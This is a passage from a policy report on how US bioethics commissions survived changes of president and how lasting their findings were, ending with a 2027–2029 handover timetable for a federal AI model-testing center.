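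*Party balance* may be a weaker protection in practice than the statistics suggest. Lewis found that agencies with limits on party membership lasted about three times as long, but his data end in 1997, when presidents seldom tested such limits. A cap on one party's seats restricts whom a president may appoint, but it does not require him to keep or replace members of the other party. After the dismissals of March 2025, only Republicans remained on the Federal Trade Commission.

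The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists rules that Congress could still use, including Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes. On a commission balanced by party, a high enough voting threshold would require at least one vote from the minority party. Such rules give a president a reason to fill the other party's seats, but they also let him, or a hostile Senate, stop the work by leaving seats empty. That risk may be acceptable for a regulator in return for restraint, but the rules are no use to an advisory commission that cannot meet. Party is also a poor measure of balance in bioethics, where members' views on the embryo matter more.

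Under *outside nomination*, the president would choose some members from lists drawn up by groups such as the National Academies or professional societies. This would limit appointments made as political favors. Gray reports that Abram became chair of the President's Commission largely because he had helped Carter win election. A president who dismissed nominated members would also offend the organizations that had proposed them. The risk is that members will act as delegates of those organizations. Capron served for eighteen years on a hospital accreditation body where health care associations named three-quarters of the members, and he found that people behave very differently when they feel answerable to such organizations. It is probably better to let outsiders propose names for only a minority of seats and give them no power to recall members.

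The President's Commission provides the best case for continuity in the staff. Capron directed its work from December 1979 until it closed, and Gray calls him its intellectual leader and the main author of several reports. When eight new commissioners arrived in 1982, the staff already knew the subjects and had drafts under way. However, Capron was a law professor on leave whom Abram had picked, not a career official.

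A career official can be the wrong choice if he comes from the agency that the commission examines. The National Commission's first executive director, Charles Lowe, came from the NIH and brought two of his staff. He took an active part in managing the work, even though the commission had to judge the ethics of research that the NIH funded. Within months the members asked him to resign. They put Michael Yesley, a career government lawyer from the Commerce Department, in charge of the staff, and he saw his job as carrying out the members' wishes. Yesley's independence from the NIH seems to have mattered more than his career status.

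Civil service rules still protect most career officials from arbitrary dismissal, but the Slaughter ruling has made that protection less certain. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the Court's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for those rules, though other precedents still support them. The Congressional Research Service also considers it an open question whether a president can directly remove an official whom a department head appointed.

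A commission can reduce the danger by choosing its own executive director, as Abram did, instead of leaving the choice to the host department, as Bush's order did for the Kass council. An AI safety institute has no commissioners to make that choice, and the US AI center has changed directors repeatedly. An institute's best protection may be a career deputy who knows the methods, staff and companies, and who normally stays when the director changes.

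## Writing findings that stay in use after the body has closed

When a body closes, nobody is left to explain its reports or press officials to act on them, so its findings last only if other people adopt them. The seven federal bodies on Capron's list produced 49 publications. Schwartz thinks only two of these publications, the National Commission's Belmont Report (1978) and the President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981), indisputably transformed public policy. Some others had a narrower but lasting influence, and many vanished almost immediately.

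Gray tried to measure this in the spring of 1993. He searched databases of court decisions, the Federal Register, medical journals and law reviews for every report by the first two commissions, and sent questionnaires to their former members and staff. The table gives his results for the President's Commission. The last column shows how many of the people who rated each report called it very successful.

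| Report | Court cases | Federal Register | Medical journals | Law reviews | "Very successful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 105 | 71 | 12 of 13 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 50 | 13 | 9 of 11 |
| *Making Health Care Decisions* | 7 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 4 of 13 |
| *Securing Access to Health Care* | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 1 of 11 |
| *Splicing Life* | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 2 of 8 |
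| *Screening and Counseling for Genetic Conditions* | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 1 of 9 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 |
| *Compensating for Research Injuries* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 12 |
| *Implementing Human Research Regulations* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| *Whistleblowing in Biomedical Research* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |

The counts are rough because the Federal Register can mention one action several times, and Gray's databases left out state laws, where *Defining Death* had its main effect. Only 14 people from the President's Commission answered the questionnaire, nine of them former staff, and they were judging their own work. But the gaps between reports are too wide for these flaws to explain.

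The reports also had different readers. Judges and law professors cited the report on life-sustaining treatment. Scholars almost ignored *Protecting Human Subjects*, and five of the commission's people said it was going unused, although two years earlier it had led to the Common Rule, the shared federal regulation that protects people who take part in research.

### Regulation: the Belmont Report and the Common Rule

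The National Commission's Belmont Report ties each of its three principles for research on people to a practice. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. The report had no direct regulatory force, but it influenced research through the people who apply the rules, especially the review boards at universities and hospitals that must approve a study before it starts. All twelve former members and staff of the National Commission who answered Gray's questionnaire named the report as a significant influence on bioethics. A few were uneasy about its success, and one complained that the principles had become a "mantra".

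The commission's more detailed reports gave officials material for regulations, though the speed varied widely. The rules on fetal research took about two months. Those on research with children became final in March 1983, six years after the report and five years after the commission closed.

By January 1981, HHS had a full set of rules for the research it paid for. The President's Commission then reviewed the 23 other federal entities that supported or regulated research under their own rules. In December 1981 it recommended that all of them adopt the HHS rules as a common core. It suggested that the president give them 180 days to settle the details and that Congress step in if they were slow, but they took nine and a half years.

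| Date | Step | President |
|---|---|---|
| December 1981 | The commission recommends common rules | Reagan |
| March 1982 | HHS publishes the recommendation for comment | Reagan |
| May 1982 | The White House's science coordinating council sets up a committee of departments to draft a reply | Reagan |
| March 1983 | The commission closes | Reagan |
| October 1983 | A permanent interagency committee takes over | Reagan |
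| June 1986 | The White House science office publishes its reply and a draft policy | Reagan |
| November 1988 | The departments propose a common rule | Reagan |
| June 1991 | Fifteen departments and agencies issue it | George H. W. Bush |
| September 2015 | The departments propose a revision | Obama |
| January 2017 | They issue the revised rule, the day before the inauguration | Obama |

The dates up to 1991 come from the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Proposed Model Federal Policy for Protection of Human Subjects* (1986) and the FDA's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). The 1991 notice credits the President's Commission by name, eight years after the commission closed.

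The recommendation outlived the commission largely because government officials had taken charge of it ten months before the commission closed. The interagency committee that followed included every department that supported or regulated research on people, and the director of the NIH office responsible for protecting research subjects chaired it. Joan Porter, a career official, was the committee's staff director in 1986 and was still the contact for questions when the rule came out in 1991, under a different president.

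The commission had also made its proposal easy to accept. It asked agencies to extend existing rules, and most of the agencies' own rules were already similar. By 1988 the remaining arguments were mostly about paperwork. Of the 66 people and institutions that commented on the proposed rule, 50 wrote about a 60-day grace period for sending in a review board's approval.

Relying on officials meant that they chose which parts of the commission's recommendations to keep. The commission wanted one office to monitor how every agency applied the rules. The officials had the NIH office coordinate policy but not monitor it, arguing that no central office could follow all the specialized regulations of a body like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The commission also wanted each research institution to name an office to receive and investigate reports of misconduct. The 1986 draft policy required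 only written procedures for reporting misconduct, and in 1991 the committee removed the word "misconduct" because other officials were still defining it.

Two decades later the departments began to revise the rule. In 2011 Obama's commission endorsed parts of their plan, including fewer duplicate reviews of studies at several sites and clearer consent forms. Officials had already published these ideas, so the commission probably deserves only modest credit for the result. In 2015 the departments formally proposed to "modernize, strengthen, and make more effective" the 1991 rule, according to Justia's *Presidential Documents September 2015* (2015). The revised rule generally requires a single review board for studies at several US sites and sets new requirements for consent, as New World Encyclopedia's *Common Rule* explains. Trump's administration kept the revised rule but postponed most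 of it until January 2019.

By then the commission that had proposed a common rule had been closed for more than thirty years. The departments did not need to revive it, because they owned the text and could change it themselves.

### The duty to publish and reply

Congress had tried to make sure that agencies would at least answer the President's Commission. A clause in govinfo's *Public Health Service Act* gave every agency the deadlines that HEW already had for the National Commission's advice. An agency had 60 days to publish a recommendation for comment and another 180 to decide on it. If it refused, it had to publish its reasons and send them to the commission within those 180 days. If it agreed, it had only to act "as expeditiously as feasible" and report what it had done, so an agency in no hurry would find it easier to agree in principle than to refuse.

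Each December the commission also had to give the president and Congress a list of the year's recommendations and what agencies had done about them.

For example, the commission issued *Protecting Human Subjects* in December 1981. HHS published the text for all the agencies on March 29, 1982, in 34 pages of the Federal Register (1982). The replies were due by September 25, 1982, but did not come out until June 3, 1986.

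The commission stayed open for six months after the missed deadline and still got no formal reply, so its closure, which Capron gives as one weakness of the clause, cannot explain why the deadline was missed. The closure did make matters worse, because it ended the December lists of unanswered recommendations.

The clause still had some value. The 1986 reply gives reasons for the decision on each recommendation, including the refusals, so critics could see which arguments they had to answer. Gray thinks the duty to reply was particularly important for the National Commission's proposals on regulation. No later bioethics commission had such a clause.

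Gray reports that when he asked former staff of the President's Commission why the report on research injuries had failed, they mentioned the lack of a duty to reply. The law that created their commission did include that duty. Either they had forgotten it or it had made so little difference that they remembered it as missing.

The simplest fix would be for agencies to send their replies to an institution that will still exist after the body closes, such as a congressional committee or the Government Accountability Office. A law could also set a deadline for agencies to act on the recommendations they accept. Neither change would force an unwilling agency to act, but officials would be less comfortable delaying if they had to report every year that nothing had happened.

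### State law: the definition of death

By the 1970s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped, and doctors needed to know whether such a patient was alive. Congress told the President's Commission to study the question and consider a uniform definition of death. The commission recommended that every state pass the same short law, which it had worked out with the national associations of doctors and lawyers and the body that drafts uniform state laws. Under this law, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped.

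When Gray wrote, a majority of states had adopted the definition. Brian and Cook‐Deegan wrote in 2017 that every state had passed a statute modeled on the report. The commission had given legislators a text to vote on, so they did not have to translate its argument into law. These statutes are also hard for a new administration in Washington to undo, since each state would have to change its own.

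Many who worked on *Defining Death* thought its reasoning was weak. Some former staff told Gray that the executive director, Capron, had suppressed dissent to keep the report in line with the view that doctors and lawyers were coming to share. One said the commission was determined to uphold that view "whether or not it had any theoretical basis". These staff had lost the argument, but Gray notes that published criticism supports their complaints. Lawmakers adopted the definition anyway, presumably because they needed a workable rule more than a theory of death.

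The weak reasoning did cause trouble later. In December 2008 the Kass council, by then chaired by Edmund Pellegrino, published *Controversies in the Determination of Death*. Most members still accepted that a patient whose whole brain has failed is dead, but they dropped the earlier commission's explanation that the brain holds the body together as a working whole. They argued instead that such a patient can no longer do what a living organism must, such as breathe unaided. No state had to change its law as a result. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the definition itself. It paused in 2023 because participants could not agree on new wording, and the 1981 text stayed in force.

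A statute adopted in fifty states is very durable but hard to correct, even when many experts think it needs correcting. A commission that wants its findings written into state law should therefore take more care with its reasoning than the immediate demand requires.

### Agency practice: *Splicing Life*

*Splicing Life* (1982), a report on human genetic engineering prompted by religious leaders, influenced the routine work of two federal agencies. After Representative Albert Gore held a House hearing on the report, the NIH set up a subcommittee on human gene therapy within its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The FDA drew on the report for its "Points to Consider", a guide for people who want to introduce engineered DNA into patients. Gray's account, which credits the report with helping to bring about the subcommittee, is more accurate than Brian and Cook-Deegan's claim that the report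 was the basis for the whole NIH committee, which dates from the 1970s.

The commission's main advantage was proposing ways for existing agencies to continue the oversight without a new agency or law. Some former members and staff thought it had been too "soothing" about the dangers. A more alarming report might have attracted more attention in 1982, but agencies would probably have found it harder to use.

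Agency practice is also easy to change, because the officials who adopted a routine can drop it. In 2019 the NIH ended its committee's review of gene therapy trials after more than thirty years and gave the committee a broader role under a new name. The FDA continued to regulate the trials.

### Courts and hospitals: the report on life-sustaining treatment

*Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* was the President's Commission's most influential report, though Congress had not asked for it. The members took up the subject after questions about dying patients kept arising in their work on *Defining Death*. They published the report in 1983, in the commission's last three months.

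Gray concludes from the two commissions that policymakers easily ignore a report issued as a commission closes. This report is a large exception. Its most important readers were judges, lawyers and hospital administrators, who had to decide whether doctors could stop treating particular patients. They had little other guidance and could use the report without waiting for a federal agency to act. By 1993 judges had cited it in 36 cases, three of them in the Supreme Court. One of the three was *Cruzan* (1990), about a woman whose parents wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. Hospitals used the report to write their policies, and one former commission member or staffer called it the "Bible" for decisions about terminally ill patients.

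Law reviews cited it 40 times from 1983 to 1989 and 31 times in the next three years or so. Part of that rise in citations per year may come from growth in the database, but there is no sign that interest was fading ten years after the commission closed.

Citations don't prove that anyone behaves differently. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), on informed consent, used good survey evidence and drew 31 law review citations, yet most people from the commission who answered Gray saw little or no effect on medical practice. One said that doctors don't take informed consent seriously, however well people write about it. The report recommended that doctors and patients share decisions, but no court, legislature or agency was responsible for making them do so.

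### NBAC: 120 recommendations and no federal law

The fullest evidence on President Clinton's commission is Elisa Eiseman's RAND study, *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003). It traces how the president, Congress, federal agencies, professional societies, foundations, other countries and international organizations responded to each of the commission's six reports, which contained 120 recommendations. These responses are a better record of where the advice went than Gray's citation counts, because an agency can adopt a recommendation without citing it.

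RAND found that Congress had passed no legislation based on the 120 recommendations. Several had more success with the agencies that fund most federal research on people, especially the NIH, which adopted them and issued guidelines based on them. That is a small share, but the count alone is a poor measure, since one recommendation may ask for a change of wording and another for a new law.

Wolf and colleagues credit NBAC with informing today's policies on the use of stored human tissue and on research in poor countries. They were arguing for a new commission, and two of them had served on NBAC, so they had reasons to be generous. A less friendly essay, *Free the National Bioethics Commission* in Issues in Science and Technology, conceded that NBAC and the Kass council had done a great deal of work, but asked what use they had been if so many issues remained unresolved.

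That question is a demanding test, since a panel's advice will not lead a president and Congress who disagree about embryos to settle the matter. The record suggests that NBAC did best where an agency could act on its own authority. The same was true of the earlier commissions, even though Congress had created them. Their main successes came through regulations, state laws and court decisions, and rarely through acts of Congress.

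### The Kass council: debate and rules

The New Atlantis's page on the Kass council, *The President's Council on Bioethics*, lists nine original publications and an anthology. Wolf and colleagues call the council's analysis of human enhancement influential, and *Beyond Therapy* (2003) is the main example. Brian and Cook-Deegan credit the council with setting out competing arguments clearly and raising fair doubts about seeking consensus for its own sake. People who disagree with the council's conclusions can still use its books, and this may be the best way for a body that reports disagreement to last.

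The council had much less effect on rules. Congress never passed the ban on cloning to produce children that the members had recommended unanimously, or the moratorium on cloning for research. The council's clearest influence on federal policy came in June 2007, when Bush's Executive Order 13435 directed the NIH to support research on stem cells obtained without harming embryos, and to take into account techniques the council had outlined. Obama revoked the order in March 2009, three months before he dismissed the council.

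It would be unfair to judge the council mainly by the rules it changed, because Bush had told the members to put explaining the issues ahead of reaching agreement. Its influence on debate is harder to establish than its effect on regulations, which are dated and written down. A reader who has thought differently about human enhancement since 2003 may not know why. That influence is therefore easy for supporters to overstate and for critics to deny.

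### The Obama commission: synthetic biology and neuroscience

In May 2010 Obama asked his new commission to study synthetic biology, the design and construction of living things with new genetic material. J. Craig Venter's team had just announced a bacterial genome built in the laboratory. The commission issued 18 recommendations that December, several with an 18-month timetable.

In February 2012 the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, launched an online scorecard to track whether anyone acted on the commission's 18 recommendations. *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012) describes the scorecard as covering action both inside and outside the federal government. At the launch, the Wilson Center had marked none of the recommendations as fulfilled and had found no federal activity on seven, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's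 *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*. The first recommendation was for a comprehensive inventory of publicly funded work in the field. The Wilson Center found no White House activity on it, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted.

By July 2012, a month after the 18 months ended, agencies had taken steps on some recommendations but had fully addressed none (Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012)). Neither an election nor a closure explains the slow response, because the president who had asked for the report was still in office and the commission that wrote it was still meeting.

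Outside tracking is a good idea for any short-lived commission, because the tracker can keep following up after the commission has closed. But the tracker also needs to be safe from cuts. In March 2025, Trump ordered the Wilson Center, itself an outside tracker, reduced to the minimum the law requires.

The evidence on neuroscience is thinner. The commission published *Gray Matters*, two volumes on the ethics of brain research, in 2014 and 2015. Wolf and colleagues say the commission's work shaped federal investment in the BRAIN Initiative, a large program to develop tools for studying the brain. Obama announced the initiative in 2013, before either volume appeared, so the commission could only have influenced how the program developed, probably including its attention to ethics. The claim is plausible, but it needs support from a more independent source because one of the white paper's authors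 had served on the commission.

### Forty years without compensation for injured research subjects

Medical research sometimes harms its participants, and the United States has no general system for treating or compensating them. The President's Commission studied the problem and published *Compensating for Research Injuries* in 1982. Those who worked on the report praised its thoroughness, but seven of the twelve who rated it called it largely or wholly unsuccessful. As Gray says, its only purpose was to change policy, which it did not do.

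He found several reasons. The commission had identified few injuries, so the problem seemed less serious than people had supposed. The "research establishment" opposed the idea, and no organized group pressed for it. Some of the commission's own people called the final recommendations indecisive.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. In *Protecting Human Subjects* the commission had also asked agencies to require researchers to report how many people took part in each study and how many suffered adverse effects. In their 1986 reply, the officials agreed that these figures would help in making compensation policy. They declined to collect them because, in a trial run, Veterans Administration hospitals had reported too many injuries in some cases and too few in others, and had confused the effects of research with those of ordinary treatment.

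The trial's difficulties were real, but the refusal left the government without evidence that could have shown whether a compensation system was necessary. The officials referred the matter to the interagency committee, which had also completed the Common Rule. That committee had continued work on a recommendation the departments wanted, but it did not do the same for one they didn't want.

Kelley Drye's *Bioethics Commission Study Released* reports that in 2011 Obama's commission took up the question again and recommended that the government explore a national system of compensation or treatment. Because its members knew that earlier panels had received no real response, they asked the White House science office either to act or to explain publicly why it was keeping things as they were. The 1978 law had entitled the President's Commission to such an explanation, but Obama's commission,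 created by executive order, could only request one.

### What the lasting findings had in common

The findings that lasted went to state legislators, judges, hospital managers and agency officials who had a decision to make and could adopt the findings without waiting for the president or Congress. The findings that failed needed federal money, required new duties for powerful institutions, or had no particular audience.

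The successful commissions also gave others text to copy into their own documents, such as an existing set of regulations for the Common Rule and a model law for the definition of death. The Belmont Report supplied principles short enough for a review board to remember. The National Commission's *Special Study* on advances in science ran to 568 pages, most of them written by a contractor who had little contact with the members. The commission's former members and staff counted the study among three complete failures, all on subjects outside their main interest, research on people. Gray argues that a topic needs a champion on the commission or its staff, which the *Special Study* lacked. The members of the President's Commission, by contrast, had themselves chosen to study life-sustaining treatment.

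Agreement with the sitting president mattered less than one might expect. Carter's appointees recommended the Common Rule, Reagan's officials drafted it and the first Bush administration issued it. By then, both parties accepted the need to protect research subjects. Doerflinger's argument for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, that advice must share an administration's moral premises to be useful, fits the disputes over embryos but not the Common Rule.

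An AI safety institute's nearest equivalent to a model law is probably a test method that other agencies can put into their contracts, or that a standards body can publish as its own. A method can outlast scores for particular models, but only if its new owners have the staff to revise it, as the departments revised the Common Rule. It would be sensible to find those owners while the institute is still open and let them help draft the method.

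The evidence for these patterns is limited. The clearest successes all come from two commissions that worked between 1974 and 1983. Congress created both, both had the right to a reply, and both worked when the field was new and many basic questions had no official answer. The three later commissions differed on all these points, so their weaker record cannot show which difference mattered. The two early commissions may also have succeeded partly because they chose questions that were nearly settled. If most agencies already followed something like the HHS rules, they might have reached a common rule without a commission, though probably later.

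The date of an assessment also matters. If the Wilson Center had scored the President's Commission's recommendation for common rules after 18 months, it would have found a committee and much discussion but no rule. RAND assessed NBAC only two years after the commission closed. Some of these early verdicts may have been too harsh, although the Obama commission's synthetic biology report is now sixteen years old and nobody has made a strong case that it changed policy.

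The failures are perhaps better evidence than the successes. The proposal to compensate injured subjects had a careful report, a legal duty to reply and a second commission's support, but these were not enough to get it adopted when the people who would have to pay opposed it.

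## Preparing for the handover

Inauguration dates are set years ahead, so a commission or AI institute can plan its handover backward from them. The next U.S. presidential inauguration is on January 20, 2029. Federal agencies have legal deadlines before that day, and a body inside an agency can schedule its handover steps to match.

### What the law requires of agencies

Most of those deadlines come from the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*. Through the 2008–2009 transition, most of the help it authorized came after the election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Congress has since added duties that start months earlier. The table lists them beside the steps a commission or institute could take. The dates for the last report and last meeting are based on the Obama commission's, which planned its own closure in 2016.

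| Time left | Date | Agencies must | A commission or institute should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Summer 2027 | (no deadline) | Choose an end date |
| 8 months | May 2028 | Name career officials to run the transition (May 7) | Publish its last long report |
| 6 months | July 2028 | (no deadline) | Name an owner for each duty that continues |
| 4 months | September 2028 | Have succession plans for senior political posts (September 15) | Hold its last meeting and start depositing records |
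| 3 months | October 2028 | Work under terms of access that the White House negotiates with each candidate (October 1) | Have its agreements signed in the department's name |
| 11 weeks | November 2028 | Have briefing materials ready (November 1) | Brief the incoming team |

The White House Office of Management and Budget supervises transition preparations by memo. Its April 2024 memo, *Implementing the Presidential Transition Act* (2024), set out the duties. In September, Miller and Whiteman (2024) told agencies in *Guidance on Presidential Transition Preparations* to certify that their succession plans and briefing materials were complete. Certification does not establish that a plan is good.

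The Presidential Transition Act does not oblige a new president to keep any commission or read any briefing. It requires agency heads to name a career official for each "major component and subcomponent", a term it leaves undefined, so the Commerce Department can decide whether the US AI center, a small unit inside NIST, gets one. The White House has to agree terms of access with the candidates only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a candidate who delays signing may leave officials with nobody to brief. *Senate Report 118-313* describes a bill, backed by a Senate committee in 2024, that would bring the briefing deadline forward, so Congress may change the dates for 2028.

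### Summer 2027: choose an end date

The Obama commission could have worked until September 30, 2017, but it wound up its work by January. Ending early let the members finish what they had started, which the Kass council could not do when the White House dismissed it in 2009. But it also left nobody to ask Trump to renew the commission.

A commission that hopes to continue could stop taking new subjects in the election year but keep its charter, its chair and a few staff until the new president's advisers have decided whether to retain it. This means paying some salaries, and the president may dismiss everyone anyway, but someone would be there to argue for keeping the commission.

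When a committee exists at an agency's discretion, the agency must give written reasons for renewing it. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the rules that the General Services Administration (GSA) rewrote that December, requires the agency head to declare the renewal essential to the agency's business and explain why no other source in government could give the same advice. The agency must also summarize what the committee has achieved. Committee members and staff should draft that summary before the election, while the people who remember the work are still there.

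An AI institute with no expiry date also needs a cutoff date, after which it starts only evaluations that it can publish before the inauguration. Accepting a large new subject in the summer of an election year is the usual sign that a body has not chosen a cutoff.

### May 2028: publish the last long report

The Obama commission published its last report, *Bioethics for Every Generation*, in 2016, eight months before the inauguration. The report covered public deliberation and ethics education, a sensible subject for a commission about to close because schools and health departments could use the report without any decision from the president.

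The staff spent much of the remaining time making the commission's work usable. The *Deliberation and Education* pages of its blog document a ten-part podcast on the commission's work, released over ten weeks, and new teaching materials, including a case in which a local health department must set its policy on flu vaccination. The blog stopped on January 15, 2017, five days before Trump took office.

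The commission held its 26th and last meeting in Philadelphia on August 31, 2016, as its *Notice of Meeting* (2016) had announced. Its last two meetings reviewed the work of bioethics commissions, and speakers from them, including Capron and Schwartz, turned their remarks into essays. The *Hastings Center Report* published the essays in May 2017 as a special report, with an introduction by Kaebnick. Using an outside journal meant the commission's review of itself could appear after the commission had closed.

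A commission that stops in May cannot study anything that comes up later. Early in 2017 Bioethics Today listed Zika, gene editing and a new health plan among the subjects that needed a commission's attention. An AI institute could hardly stop testing for eight months, because its results go out of date too fast. It can instead publish a short report, including the full method, on each model as it finishes testing, so that a sudden closure would waste weeks of work rather than years.

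A body that takes this step too late ends up with drafts in an archive. Georgetown University holds the Kass council's unpublished report on organ transplantation, dated June 2009, the month the council's members were dismissed.

### July 2028: name an owner for each duty that continues

Within a year of a public report from a committee that advises the president, the law requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress what has become of the recommendations. The committee's charter must name whoever is responsible for doing so. If the Obama commission submitted its last report in May 2016, the month on its cover, the response to Congress was due by May 2017, under Trump. This duty is weaker than the one agencies owed the President's Commission, because it requires no public comment and no reply to the committee. But it still applies after the committee closes, and a commission can check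 before then that the office named in its charter knows about the task.

Before a handover, an AI institute should settle who keeps its unpublished test questions and who will answer a developer that offers an unreleased model. It should assign both duties to career posts, because political appointees often leave even when the president stays. In the last three two-term presidencies, an average of 43 percent of secretaries, deputy secretaries and undersecretaries left between Election Day and the sixth month of the second term, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Planning still underway for presidential transition*.

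The drawback is that whoever takes over the work may keep only the parts they like, as the officials who wrote the Common Rule did. Failure at this step is hard to notice because the first sign is usually a missed deadline that nobody mentions.

### September 2028: deposit the records

An advisory committee must file copies of its reports with the Library of Congress, along with consultants' background papers where appropriate. The rest of its records usually fall under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 6.2* (2015), which makes most substantive records permanent, including minutes, transcripts, briefing books, drafts, unpublished studies, and members' emails about the work. These must go to the National Archives when they are 15 years old or when the committee ends, whichever comes first. The committee can destroy spending records after six years.

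A closing committee therefore has to do at once what a continuing one can spread over 15 years. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 6.2* (2024) tells it to send box and folder lists and a copy of its charter, and to leave any administrative papers it cannot yet destroy with its host agency. Committees that advise the president may instead come under the Presidential Records Act, and GRS 6.2 does not apply to those that do. Long before it starts packing, a commission should ask its lawyers which law governs its files.

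After Trump dissolved his commission on election integrity in January 2018, the White House records office had to write to former members asking for documents they had not handed over, including text messages. Stern (2018), the National Archives' general counsel, described this in a letter to a watchdog group that feared the records would be lost. Members are much easier to reach, and more likely to cooperate, while their commission is still meeting.

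The official copy of the bioethics commissions' records goes to the government, but researchers can also use the archive at Georgetown University. The library's guide to its *Bioethics Research Library Archives* lists reports, transcripts, letters and the commissions' websites, going back to the National Commission of 1974. The library has put some of them online.

The completeness of each collection depended largely on who made the effort to preserve the records. The Obama commission gave its records to Georgetown in 2017. The *Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues Records* fill about six cubic feet and include meeting files, research files and teaching materials. The library does not know where most of the material in the *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Records* came from, though it thinks NBAC probably supplied it.

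The *President's Council on Bioethics Records* fill less than two cubic feet and lack the briefing books for 13 of the Kass council's 37 meetings. All 13 meetings were among the first 19, years before the council's sudden closure, so the closure probably did not cause this gap. The library had collected many of the early books, and the later ones came from Pellegrino's executive assistant. The closure may explain why the archived website has nothing on the final meeting.

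Storing copies in several places is an easy way to protect an agency's records, because a new administration controls the old web addresses. The University of North Texas keeps a copy of NBAC's website from October 3, 2001, the day NBAC expired (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 2001). The New Atlantis, a journal, hosts the Kass council's reports. A university archive would suit an AI institute's published methods, but its secret test questions and what companies have told it in confidence need a custodian inside the government.

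### October 2028: sign agreements in the department's name

The US AI center's agreements with developers should be with the Commerce Department, so that neither side has a reason to start over if the center changes its name or director again. An understanding between a director and a company's safety team may not last after the director or members of the team leave.

The transition act offers a good model for wording an agreement on testing. Under the act, the GSA signs a memorandum with each presidential candidate about office space and other help. Each memorandum names the candidate's representative, who can be replaced without a new memorandum. Changes to the terms must be in writing, and either side must normally give three days' written notice before departing from them. A testing agreement could use all three terms, probably with a longer notice period.

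Department lawyers will take longer over a testing agreement with a developer than a small center would, and a new secretary can still cancel it. It is better to sign before the election, since a new team may see anything signed afterward as an attempt to limit its choices. If a developer asks whom it is now dealing with, or releases a model without the usual test, that is a sign that the agreement relied too much on particular people.

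### November 2028: brief the incoming team

According to Miller and Whiteman's memo, an agency's briefing should cover at least its organization, budget, leaders, dealings with Congress, and the five to ten most pressing matters a new administration will face. A small center has to compete for a place among its department's most pressing matters. Its best claim is probably an upcoming deadline, such as an expiring agreement or the end of its funding.

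The center's staff cannot contact the candidates' advisers freely. In 2024, officials needed written approval before dealing with a transition team on anything related to their duties. Briefings could generally include only what a member of the public could obtain on request, so confidential test results could not be shared until the special terms of access applied. After the election, the winner's transition team sends review teams to only some agencies. If more than one candidate has not conceded after five days, agencies must try to give each of them equal access.

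A briefing also shows a hostile reader what to cut, but the risk is worth taking because officials who have never heard of a body can end it by missing a deadline. The briefing should explain what the body does, what it costs and what stops if it closes, and leave out the outgoing president's reasons for creating it. It must reach the right appointees, who should know the body's purpose by March.

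### Carrying on outside government: the National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defense, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission worked through the change from Trump to Biden and published its final report in March 2021. It closed that October, but the team behind the report continued with Schmidt's backing (Miller, 2021, *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, *Air & Space Forces Magazine*).

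The Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) announced its launch on October 5. Schmidt headed the new body, and his board included Robert Work, who had helped him lead the commission. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, had been the commission's executive director, according to the project. The handover took days, whereas presidents have needed months to replace a bioethics commission. The staff kept their contacts and their knowledge of the subject, and because the project is a private foundation, no president or Congress can abolish it by cutting its budget.

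The project did give up the commission's official standing. Federal rules on open meetings do not cover committees that private bodies create and run, and agencies have no duty to answer them. The project is a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation, so one donor has much influence over what it studies. Its mission is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness, which is narrower than the public interest in AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) called its first report, published that September after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, the staff's own synthesis and not a consensus.

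This route suits a commission better than a testing institute. Former commissioners can keep writing reports with private money, but former testers would need companies to give them unreleased models, and they could not see classified information without the government's permission. The commission had also finished its work on good terms with Congress, and few bodies have a chair who can pay for a successor.

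### January 2027 and January 2029

The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will die, so supporters of putting the US AI center into law may have to reintroduce theirs. The new Congress will also decide the budget for fiscal 2029, which runs from October 2028 to September 2029. Unless Congress passes only a stopgap, that budget will set the center's funding for the first eight months of the next presidency.

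The 120th Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029, is probably the last that could create an AI commission in time to be useful before the 2029 inauguration. A commission that started as slowly as the National Bioethics Advisory Commission or Obama's bioethics commission might finish one report by the end of 2028 if Congress created it in mid-2027, but would almost certainly finish none if Congress waited until mid-2028.

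A new president will take office on January 20, 2029, because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. The center's annual funding will expire on September 30 of that year, along with any advisory committees that Trump renews in 2027 for the usual two years.

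## The US center for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

The US center for testing AI models has been through one change of president, in January 2025, and most of its work continued. It was disrupted more in 2026, under the same president. Between April and November of that year, one director served for only days and another for three months, the center stopped publishing most or all of its reports, and the White House became involved in running it.

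### Founding without a law, 2023 and 2024

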